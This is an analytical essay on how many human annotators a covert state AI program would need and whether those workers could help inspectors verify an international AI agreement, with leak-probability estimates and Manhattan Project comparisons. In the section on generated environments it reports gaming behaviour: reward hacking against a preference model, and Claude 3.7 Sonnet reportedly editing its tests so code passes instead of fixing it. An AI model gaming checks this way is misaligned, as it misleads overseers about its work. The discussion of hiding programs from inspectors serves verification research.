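When the judges compared the two copies directly, they chose the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimate that the AI's ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ratings. But the tasks were easy, such as summarizing Reddit posts. A model that can rate those summaries might not detect that a debt memo leaves out next year's loan repayment.

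Lambert describes how developers later extended AI feedback to grading against rubrics in fields where no program can check the answer. Models can also write the rubrics. In *Writer-R1* (2026), researchers trained a small model to write them for open-ended writing tasks, using 19,000 examples generated by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. When DeepSeek-V3 revised its writing using these rubrics, it scored 0.803, the same as with rubrics that people had curated. Two later DeepSeek models scored 0.022 and 0.026 higher with the machine-written rubrics than with the curated ones.

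DeepSeek has applied the idea to a very large model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the usual reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, and trained the large model both to produce answers and to grade them against rubrics. DeepSeek says the method performs better "with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", which could mean a hundred annotations or many thousands.

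DeepSeek still uses people. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company involved more subject experts in defining what counts as good pre-training text for a later model. DeepSeek may need only a few experts if software applies their criteria to the text.

### Verifiable rewards

A model needs no ratings at all if a program can check its answers. The best-known test of this is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the method. The model attempted each question 16 times, and a program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the required format. The training then compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

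A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, leaving format aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are the same and training has no basis for favoring any of them, which is why developers avoid tasks that a model never solves.

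Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. No annotator had shown it how to reason through a problem, although its pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

People wrote most of the questions in DeepSeek's collection, but for other purposes. The collection included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. A secret program could copy many such questions from the internet without the question writers finding out.

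R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore used annotators when it made R1, a more polished version. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote further examples by imitating their edits, and people checked the results. In a later stage, annotators also checked model-written reasoning for tasks such as writing and translation. To rate helpfulness, DeepSeek used a model instead of annotators. The model judged each pair of answers four times and produced 66,000 pairs for the reward model.

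| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as judge (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The annotators' edits can't account for all of these differences, because DeepSeek also added model-generated data and further reinforcement learning. R1 was far better at following instructions and handling open-ended requests, but barely better at competition mathematics and somewhat worse at science. A reward for keeping to one language also slightly lowered the model's performance. Following instructions matters in any model, but software can check many of the instructions in the instruction-following test, such as a word limit, so a secret program could train for them without annotators.

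The method works less well where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek found that long training against scores from a preference-based reward model could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores higher without giving better answers. It used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. For tasks without a reliable signal, it had people annotate examples. V4's rubric grading, which came more than a year later, may have reduced this problem, but the evidence comes from DeepSeek itself.

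A small set of examples can also take a lot of work to produce. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs in one stage of training a Qwen model, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But each question had to be as hard as possible without being beyond the model, and finding such questions took substantial computing power. The next stage covered more than 20 subjects, and Alibaba didn't publish the number of examples. Patel and AJ believe the number was much larger, and they point out that Alibaba benefits from looking efficient.

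### Tasks and environments that models write

Once training has used up the questions on the internet, developers need new ones, which are now most of what vendors' experts sell. Models can also write many of these questions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 tasks for training a model to use tools, and machines wrote the requests for 64% of them.

For 4,417 of these tasks, DeepSeek's software also built the simulated environment. Given a category such as travel planning, a model collected data from the internet into a database and wrote tools for searching it. It then proposed a simple task, along with a solution and a program to check answers, and made the task harder step by step. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A plan that fits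 is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

The 24,667 programming tasks came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, report faults and publish repairs. These programmers had already done the expert work for their own reasons. A model installed each piece of software and confirmed that the programmer's repair made failing tests pass without causing other tests to fail.

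A secret program wouldn't have to invent these methods. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents an open-source system that has generated 1,000 environments in areas such as shopping and finance. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes building tasks from public software tools, documents and code, and creating more by planting faults in an existing environment. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers several more systems, including one in which models break working computer setups to create repair problems.

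These methods work best for activities that leave complete records online, as software development does and much industrial work does not. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes training a model for the semiconductor industry by starting with real work scenarios that experts had reviewed and using software to expand them into environments and tasks. The experts may have done only a small share of the work, but the rest depended on their contribution.

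A model could generate a simulated workplace for the debt memo in the same way, but it would have more trouble inventing the reasons an experienced lender might turn down a company whose ratios look fine.

Generated environments also contain mistakes. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to build copies of websites that are too buggy to be useful. Graders are a particular problem because models find their loopholes. According to Patel and AJ, an outside evaluator found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would edit the tests for its code to make them pass instead of fixing the code. A secret program that let models write all its tasks and graders would risk training a model to cheat, so it would want people to check for such errors.

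### Borrowed judgment

Annotators had already helped train some of the models that replaced them in these experiments. PaLM 2 had learned to follow instructions before Lee and colleagues used it to rate answers, and they describe training on its ratings as a form of distillation. Anthropic's chatbot had learned from human ratings of helpfulness before it criticized its own answers. A program that uses such models benefits from the earlier annotators' work without hiring annotators of its own.

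Some of this judgment comes from sources other than annotators. Bai and colleagues mostly used a pretrained model with no further training to choose the less harmful answer, giving it a few examples to imitate. The model had learned about harm largely from ordinary text.

Distillation can transfer a great deal of skill. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics and programming, and then trained a single model on their outputs. That model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning eliminated the difference. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, which did better than their original versions.

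A program can avoid new witnesses in this way only if it can obtain a suitable model. A state might get one from a company on its territory, or query a commercial model from abroad, although the provider could notice and record millions of queries. Downloading a model that anyone can use, such as DeepSeek's R1, is safer, and an agreement signed now couldn't remove every copy of R1.

Developers can train on other models' output by accident. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3's pre-training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models, though it says it included them unintentionally. Some of what OpenAI's annotators taught those models may therefore have reached V3 through ordinary web pages.

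But distillation is mainly useful for catching up. A program that wants to surpass every model it can obtain will need new tasks that are hard for those models, and a way to check the answers.

Developers can also reuse old human work by training on public datasets. Lee and colleagues took the human choices in their experiment from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, so even their model trained with human feedback needed no new raters until the final evaluation. The original raters, like the people behind the public data in Llama 2, could not tell an investigator anything about a model later trained on their work. But these datasets become much less useful as models improve.

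### What developers still buy

Developers still pay for a lot of human work, which is odd if these substitutes work so well. However, Anthropic reportedly only discussed spending $1 billion on environments, and that money would presumably pay for software as well as expert labor.

Each large developer could be spending about $1 billion a year on human data of all kinds, but this is unproven. Mercor's sales to companies that build foundation models ran at an annual rate of about $1.1 billion in the first half of 2026, and Surge took in $1.2 billion in 2024. If five developers had bought all of that, they would have spent an average of $460 million each. Spending on other vendors and the developers' own teams could account for the rest of the $1 billion.

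Demand has moved to subjects that are harder to check. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, while several saw rapid growth in demand for office tasks such as filing reports and updating customer records. Patel and AJ report that developers recruit people with science doctorates to write difficult questions and rubrics. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of how well models handle medical conversations.

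The strongest claim that models still need people comes from a company that sells environments. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), an essay on the website of their company Mechanize, argues that experts' unwritten knowledge is now the bottleneck to AI progress, and invites software engineers to apply for jobs there. Many of Barber and Denain's interviewees work for similar startups. DeepSeek and Alibaba have the opposite incentive, since a developer looks more impressive if its model needed little human help. Patel and AJ sell neither models nor training data. They consider good data essential, but they also describe how much of it models can generate.

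Besiroglu and colleagues argue that future progress depends on full-time specialists who spend months on their tasks, and that contractors who work sporadically can't do the job. Even if they are right, contractors would be no more useful as witnesses, because a secret program would rather employ a small permanent staff anyway.

### Whether paying for data means needing it

A developer's spending on human data shows that it expects the data to be worth more than it costs, but not that it needs the data to make a capable model. OpenAI, for example, is projected to spend $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Another $1 billion of human data would pay for itself if it made that computing 5.3% more productive (1 / 19). A developer might buy the data for an even smaller gain in a market where customers switch to whichever model is slightly better.

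Developers pay part of the price of some tasks to keep them from competitors, which a secret program does not need to do and which does not make a model more capable. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks the seller may also offer to others. If a shared task costs $1,000 and an exclusive one costs $5,000, the developer pays $4,000 for exclusivity.

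Much of the rest goes to qualities that matter most in consumer products, such as a pleasant tone, good answers in dozens of languages and polite refusals. The annotation work that Anthropic's system cards mention seems to be largely of this kind. A model for a few hundred engineers in a closed laboratory could be blunt, work in one language and answer questions that a public chatbot should refuse. Safety training may not need many people either. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI used only synthetic data in one method for making its reasoning models safer. A military user would still want to know that a model won't leak secrets or delete files, but could have its own staff test for that.

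However, the first $10 million of human data may add a lot to a model while the last $100 million adds little, so a program that bought none might lose much more than 5%. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical frontier models, one with expert tasks and one without, which would be very expensive. The closest published example is R1-Zero, a narrow model from early 2025.

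The loss also depends on what the secret model is for. Software can check much of a model's work in programming, mathematics and the search for security flaws. A model for intelligence analysis or military planning would be harder to train with such checks, because experts disagree about the right answers and it may take years to find out who was right.

### How many people would remain

Suppose a secret program uses all of these substitutes and also has experts write 10,000 tasks from scratch. If each task takes five hours, which is within the range of time limits that Mercor's retail expert worked under, the writing takes 50,000 hours. At 2,000 hours per person, that is a year of full-time work for 25 people, fewer than the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT.

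Both inputs are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each.

| Number of expert tasks | 1 hour each | 5 hours each | 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | fewer than 1 person | 2 to 3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

The bottom row is conceivable. A developer that spent $1 billion on tasks at $1,000 each would get a million tasks, which would take 2,500 people a year to write at five hours each. A secret program that wanted to match the best commercial models in every subject might need work on that scale, unless models wrote most of the tasks. But writing all of DeepSeek-V3.2's roughly 85,000 tool-use tasks by hand, at five hours each, would have taken only about 213 experts a year.

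The 25 people would also have no time to check each other's work. If half their drafts are useless, they need to write 20,000 to get 10,000 good ones. If a second expert also spends another five hours trying to solve each draft without seeing the answer, the total rises to 200,000 hours, or 100 people.

The range of subjects also limits how small the team can be. Alibaba's later training stage covered more than 20 subjects, and a program with 25 people would have little more than one expert for each. It would need 60 people to have three experts in each of 20 subjects, with one to write problems, another to solve them and a third to review them.

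A program that can start from a good public model and accepts a less polished result therefore seems to need a few dozen to a few hundred people. It could need fewer if it concentrated on programming, because GitHub already supplies many of the tasks and the program's own engineers could check the rest.

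## Whether a state could keep its annotation workforce secret or uninformed

A state that needs a few dozen to a few hundred people for the human part of its AI training could tell them the purpose of their work and try to keep them quiet. It could also hide the purpose from them, or let them work openly on a legal model and copy what they produce for the secret program. These options differ in cost and in who could reveal the program.

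### A small vetted staff

In the simplest arrangement, the state hires the experts itself, checks their backgrounds and has them work in closed facilities. All of them know whose model they are working on and probably that it is secret. Many also see enough of its output to judge how good it is. They don't need to know how many chips the program has or where the chips are.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, treats this division of knowledge as the central principle for protecting AI training methods. Its intended readers are developers who want to keep spies out. A covert program would have much the same problem, but it would also be hiding from inspectors.

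Their strictest levels of protection involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these rules to disrupt work more than rules for protecting a model's files would, because files can sit on one guarded server, while methods exist in conversations, documents and people's heads. The experts they consulted thought spies of every skill level could exploit human weaknesses. An employee may say too much at a conference or over dinner.

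Vetting also takes time, with a standard US government background check lasting months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Developers often learn what a model is bad at only by testing it. If a test in March shows that the model is weak in tax law, a commercial developer can ask a vendor for tax lawyers and probably have them at work within weeks. A program that spends nine months vetting each specialist wouldn't have them at work until December.

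Some experts will refuse secret annotation work. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. A surgeon with a practice might also refuse to move. An authoritarian government could order her to come, but it would have trouble telling whether she was doing her best work.

The program could relax the rules for annotators. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that the strictest protection need only cover the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models. Looser rules would make hiring easier, but the annotators would live ordinary lives among people they could tell about the work.

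### Ordinary vendors who do not know the purpose

A program could instead buy from vendors, who would find the tax lawyers quickly and charge the market price. The annotators would know their tasks, and the vendors' managers would also know the name on the contract. Only the people who write the specifications and receive the finished work would know its purpose.

The data would probably be worse, though, because the program would have to hide its best model's answers from the annotators. It couldn't easily send out work on military planning either, because the subject alone might make a vendor curious.

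Annotators who don't know that a project is secret also have no particular reason to keep quiet about it. They sign confidentiality agreements, but they may still describe a strange project to a friend or on a forum. The program can't tell them to be especially careful without revealing that there is something to hide. A vendor that doesn't know about the secret will likewise protect this customer's documents no better than anyone else's, and Scale AI left some of its largest customers' documents open to anyone with the link. The vendor's invoices and payroll records would also still exist after the project ended.

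### A lawful program that shares its data

Most proposed agreements would leave some AI development legal. A state could have a lawful developer hire annotators for a declared model, then use copies of the data to train a secret one. The annotators would know whose model they were hired to train and could describe their work truthfully to an inspector. Only the people involved in the copying would know about the second use.

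Annotation data works fairly well when reused this way. Meta trained Llama 2 partly on comparisons that people had made for other companies' models. Problems with checkable answers should transfer even better, because the answer to a mathematics question doesn't depend on which model attempts it.

The data becomes less useful as the secret model surpasses the lawful one. A lawful developer buys tasks that its own model sometimes fails, and a secret model that always solves them learns almost nothing from them. Ratings of the lawful model's weaker answers also become less useful. So this arrangement could help a secret program reach the legal limit and perhaps go a little beyond it, but going far beyond it would require harder tasks.

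Those harder tasks could expose a secret program. If a developer is allowed to train models only up to a certain level of ability but pays experts to write problems far above that level, an inspector could reasonably ask why it needs them. The developer might answer that it is preparing for a higher limit or testing for dangerous abilities, and either could be true.

### China's domestic supply

China probably has enough annotators at home for any of these arrangements. In 2024 its National Data Administration chose seven cities to host data annotation bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. The following year the agency said that the bases had an annotation workforce of about 58,000 and that their datasets had been used for more than 160 large models.

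The agency promotes the industry, so it has a reason to choose generous figures. Much of Chinese annotation is also labeling images, speech and road scenes, and a person who outlines pedestrians can't write a restructuring problem for a banker. The 58,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many lawyers and scientists a secret program could call on.

It is a better guide to how easily a state could hide a small group. A team of 300 would be about 0.5% of the bases' workforce, and the team of 25 estimated for 10,000 tasks would be about 0.04%. Neither would show up in employment statistics. Chinese courts and police would also control access to the vendors' records, so a foreign inspector would need China's cooperation to see them.

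Even so, Chinese companies have hired video labelers in Kenya through middlemen, and Mercor has looked for clients among Chinese developers. A large domestic industry evidently doesn't stop companies from buying foreign work when it is cheaper or better, although a government could forbid this for a secret project. None of this is evidence that China has or plans such a project.

### The operators at Oak Ridge

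The best-known attempt to run a huge secret project with uninformed workers is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its workforce peaked at nearly 129,000, according to AI Frontiers. Turnover was high, so far more people worked on it over time, around half a million by historians' estimates.

Oak Ridge, a Tennessee town that the US Army built for the Manhattan Project, grew to about 75,000 people. Its Y-12 plant separated uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. Y-12 had 1,152 separators called calutrons. Each sent a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms slightly more, so the two kinds landed in different pockets.

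Y-12 employed about 22,000 people at its peak. Many of the calutron operators were young women from the surrounding area, often just out of high school. They sat at tall panels and turned knobs to keep the meter needles within a set range. Their supervisors told them which readings were good but not what the machine did. Most did not learn what they had been making until the United States announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

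Their ignorance didn't hurt production. Physicists from Berkeley had run the first calutrons, and Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer in charge of the district, noticed that the young women were producing more with the machines. He and the physicist Ernest Lawrence arranged a production race between the women and Lawrence's scientists, and the women won. Nichols thought they won because they followed instructions, while the scientists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

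### Who gave the project away

The spies who did the most damage knew what they were working on. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. George Koval, the Soviet source at Oak Ridge, was an Army technician who checked radiation levels. He had scientific training, and his job took him through much of the site. Soviet military intelligence had recruited him before the Army drafted him.

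David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, fits this pattern less neatly. He testified that he learned he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a Soviet agent. Being told what his work was for made him a useful spy, and he supplied sketches of parts he had helped to make. An inspectorate could similarly inform annotators by publishing a description of the work it was looking for.

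Loose talk was far more common than espionage in the Manhattan Project. The Army's official history records more than 1,500 cases over roughly three years in which secret information reached unauthorized people. If 129,000 people worked on the project throughout, that is about four cases per 1,000 workers a year. The real rate was higher, since 129,000 was the peak and investigators can't have caught every case.

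Uninformed people could also reveal that a secret project existed without knowing its purpose. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article about a forbidden city in New Mexico headed by the scientist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The writer had heard local rumors while on vacation there, including some about chemical weapons and a ray that could stop engines. At Oak Ridge, people noticed that trainloads of material arrived and almost nothing seemed to leave.

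In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded, without information from any worker on the project, that they were working on a bomb. If a covert AI program took 60 well-known specialists out of public life, their colleagues might notice too.

So keeping workers uninformed protected the bomb's design fairly well but did a poor job of hiding the project's existence. That was enough in wartime, because neither Germany nor Japan could ask to inspect Los Alamos. Under an AI agreement with inspections, a rumor about a guarded building might justify a visit, even if it were wrong about what went on there.

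### What an annotator sees that an operator did not

Calutron operators watched a meter needle and never saw the uranium, so nothing in front of them suggested a bomb. An annotator who compares a model's memos reads the product itself. Even if the project has a code name, a credit analyst can tell when its memos are better than any she has seen from a public model, although she may need to read dozens to be confident.

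An operator also did her job well without understanding it. An expert who writes problems to defeat a model does better if she can watch it fail. If a program can accept some wasted problems, it can deny her access to the model, and she will then understand less about her work, as the operator did.

Oak Ridge workers also lived in a fenced town, where the Army recruited some residents to report on the others. Annotators mostly work at home. The Army had to keep the secret for under three years, during a war that most workers wanted to help win. A covert AI program might run much longer and without that goodwill.

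Annotators are in one respect easier to mislead than the operators, who wondered about their work because they knew it was secret and strange. An annotator knows that she is training an AI model, which is an ordinary job. The only thing she doesn't know is that this particular model is illegal, and she may see nothing in her work that would make her suspect it.

### The odds that somebody talks

A simple formula gives the chance of at least one leak in a year. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking, and they act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

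P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 30,000 uninformed annotators each have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing something useful in a year. The formula gives a 3% chance that at least one of them does. For 300 informed staff, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, it gives 26%. On these numbers the larger workforce is safer, because each annotator has little to reveal.

But the result depends on p, and nobody has measured p for annotation work.

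| People | p = 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |

An uninformed workforce of 30,000 is safer than a workforce of 300 only if each member is less than a hundredth as likely to leak. That seems plausible for people who write problems without seeing a model, but much less so for testers who spend months using the model's best version.

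What counts as a leak matters just as much. At the Manhattan Project's rate of loose talk, roughly 0.4% of workers a year, a leak among 30,000 people would be practically certain, but most of that talk probably revealed nothing to an enemy. For annotators, p should count only remarks that reach an inspector and would help one. Legal protection for whistleblowers could raise p.

### Grimes's estimates

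The physicist David Robert Grimes made the best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he argued that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. His lowest estimate of p, about four leaks per million people a year, came from the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes assumed that the program had about 30,000 participants and stayed secret for six years.

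He then estimated how long some popular conspiracy theories could have stayed secret if they were true. According to Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy*, a faked moon landing would have come out within 3.7 years and a suppressed cure for cancer within 3.2, while a climate change fraud could have lasted from 3.7 to 26.8 years, depending on how many people were in on it.

Grimes's p gives a 12% chance of a leak in a year for 30,000 annotators. For 300 informed staff, it gives 0.1%, far below the 26% in the earlier example. But he counted roughly the whole agency, and many of its employees presumably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 3,000 knew, a leak after the same six years would imply a p ten times higher.

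Critics have attacked both the mathematics and the choice of cases. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* endorses the writer Martin Robbins's complaint that a basic error at the start throws off the whole model. One flaw is visible in Grimes's formula for the chance of exposure within t years among N people:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The part in the inner brackets is the chance of at least one leak in a year, so it cannot exceed 1. Under this formula, a conspiracy with fifty expected leaks a year is therefore exposed hardly any sooner than one with five, and even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. With the simpler formula and the roughly 411,000 participants Grimes assumed, a moon-landing hoax would reach 95% in 1.8 years instead of 3.7. For 30,000 people the two formulas nearly agree,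 so the flaw makes little difference here.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen calls Grimes's study seriously flawed and notes that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. Grimes could calculate a leak rate for PRISM only because somebody leaked it. Programs that stay secret never enter the data, so his method would tend to make leaks look more likely than they are. Counting people who knew nothing has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

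### Shared suspicion and shared fear

Annotators don't act independently either. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a careless document reveals to all 30,000 annotators what they are working on. If each then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, about 30 people would come forward, so a leak is almost certain in such a year. In other years the chance of a leak is still 3%. The overall chance is about 8% a year (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.03), and most of it comes from the careless document.

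An inspector might find those 30 people more useful than 30 unconnected reports spread over many years, because the people could confirm each other's accounts. However, 30 people repeating one rumor can also appear to confirm each other.

Punishing one person for talking can make everyone else less likely to talk. If the state punishes one of its 300 informed staff and the others become ten times less likely to talk, the chance of a leak in a year falls from 26% to 3%. Punishment could also make a leak more likely, if it convinces someone that the program is worth exposing.

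### What the AI Futures Project's model leaves out

The most detailed recent modeling of covert AI programs is mostly about chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that his team imagined the Chinese Communist Party hiding a project under a hydroelectric power station. The team worked out how much power the project would need, how it would get smuggled chips and how quickly its AI would improve. His description doesn't include the number of staff or mention annotators.

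AI Futures Project's *Plan A* lists open questions about computing power, model theft and gains from distillation, but not about how many people a covert project would need or where it would get its human data. It recommends faster work on lie detectors, which could help with a vetted staff, but an annotator who didn't know about the project would pass even a perfect test.

The omission may be reasonable if chips are the tighter limit. A reader's comment on the list quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group also estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, by a factor of about six. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, the total slowdown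 would be about 36 times. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the group concluded that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

A leak becomes much more likely over a decade. If each of 300 informed staff has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking each year, the chance that at least one leaks rises from 26% in one year to 95% in ten. If each of 30,000 uninformed annotators has a one-in-a-million chance each year, the chance of at least one leak rises from 3% to 26%.

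Turnover makes this worse for a vetted staff, because people who leave still know the secret. If a tenth of the 300 left and were replaced each year, 570 people would know by the tenth year, and the chance of a leak over the decade would be about 99%. The program could reduce that risk by using its experts for a year and then relying on the tasks they had written, but those tasks would eventually become too easy for its model.

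## What annotation workers could add to the verification of an agreement

An annotator who comes across a secret program today has nobody in particular to tell. An agreement could set up an office to take her report, protect her from her employer and perhaps pay her. The argument for including annotators in such a scheme has four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes many annotators.
2. Some of them will learn of a violation.
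3. Some of those who learn of it will report it.
4. Their reports will be specific enough for an inspector to act on.

The expected number of useful reports is the number of annotators multiplied by the share who learn of the violation, the share of those who report it, and the share of reports that are specific enough. If any of these shares is very small, even a large workforce can produce few useful reports. For example, with 10,000 annotators and invented rates of 1%, 5% and 50%, inspectors could expect 2.5 useful reports (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5).

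### What verification researchers propose

Most detailed plans for checking an AI agreement focus on chips, but many also use human sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Five include protection for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and two would monitor where AI researchers work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself. Three layers monitor chips, through features built into them, taps on the network between them, or sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. These human layers need little new technology, so states could set them up quickly. But Baker and colleagues consider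 their reliability unclear, because a violator might involve only a small group of well-vetted people and keep them under surveillance.

The report on computing power counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and warns that these lists probably leave out suppliers' staff. Annotators are also missing from its table of employees who might know about a violation. The suppliers in that table provide chips, energy and data center equipment. Leaving out annotators is understandable because they can't see the computing power.

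The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published several papers on verification. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues, and judge whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective". They focus on pre-training but say future agreements may have to cover post-training, where annotators do most of their work.

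*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. It does not mention annotators or data vendors, but under one mechanism inspectors would examine what they produce. The inspectors would review training data for forbidden improvements, which might mean too much AI-generated material or material on a banned subject. Scher says methods for proving which data trained a model need more research, and inspectors could use them only on chips they already monitor.

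### Whether a violation needs many annotators

The first premise describes commercial developers well, but a secret program could probably manage with a few dozen to a few hundred people. One reply is that an agreement would make human work more attractive, because AI feedback and machine-written tasks save labor by using computing power, which a program that has to hide its chips may be short of.

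Evidence from annotation workers could matter for verifying limits on post-training, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). The limit would be 10²³ for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10²² would need approval, and the developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data.

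Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 and take around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate they would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, or twenty at half their theoretical speed, which Baker and colleagues say is common in training. A small group could download a public model and post-train it past the limit without owning enough chips to attract an inspector.

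The limit also allows a lot of post-training. Suppose a model has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token and then learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations. If each attempt at a task is 10,000 tokens long, 10²³ operations are enough for about 31 million attempts. DeepSeek used 5.3 million for R1-Zero. At 64 attempts per task, the group could use nearly 500,000 tasks before breaking the limit. Even an annotator who knew that a project was enormous therefore couldn't infer a violation from that.

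Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Smaller facilities also employ fewer people who could reveal what they are doing. The number of annotators depends on the data a program needs rather than on the size of its building, so they could remain a source of evidence when a data center is too small to find. But a group with 16 chips might also make do with 25 expert annotators.

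Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce how many people AI development needs. They suggest that organizational leaders, data center workers and people overseeing AI systems might remain, but their examples don't include annotators.

### Asking annotators who have noticed nothing

Few annotators would recognize a violation, but an inspector can still learn from those who don't know they have seen one. Baker and colleagues propose asking employees to check their employer's declarations. The developer puts its claims on a computer in a guarded room, where an employee reads the claims about her own work. Representatives of both sides supervise her without seeing the screen. The inspector takes a hash of the claims, without reading them, to check that the developer has made the same claims elsewhere.

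An annotator could do this too. Suppose a developer declares that 400 people wrote finance tasks for one model from March to May. A credit analyst who worked on the project until August and was in a Slack channel with 900 members can contradict the declaration without knowing anything about chips or treaties.

Inspectors could also question a random sample of workers instead of waiting for volunteers. If 50 of the 5,000 people on a project know something important, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only half of those who know would admit it when asked, inspectors need about 600 interviews for the same chance of finding one who will, which would take 150 hours at 15 minutes each.

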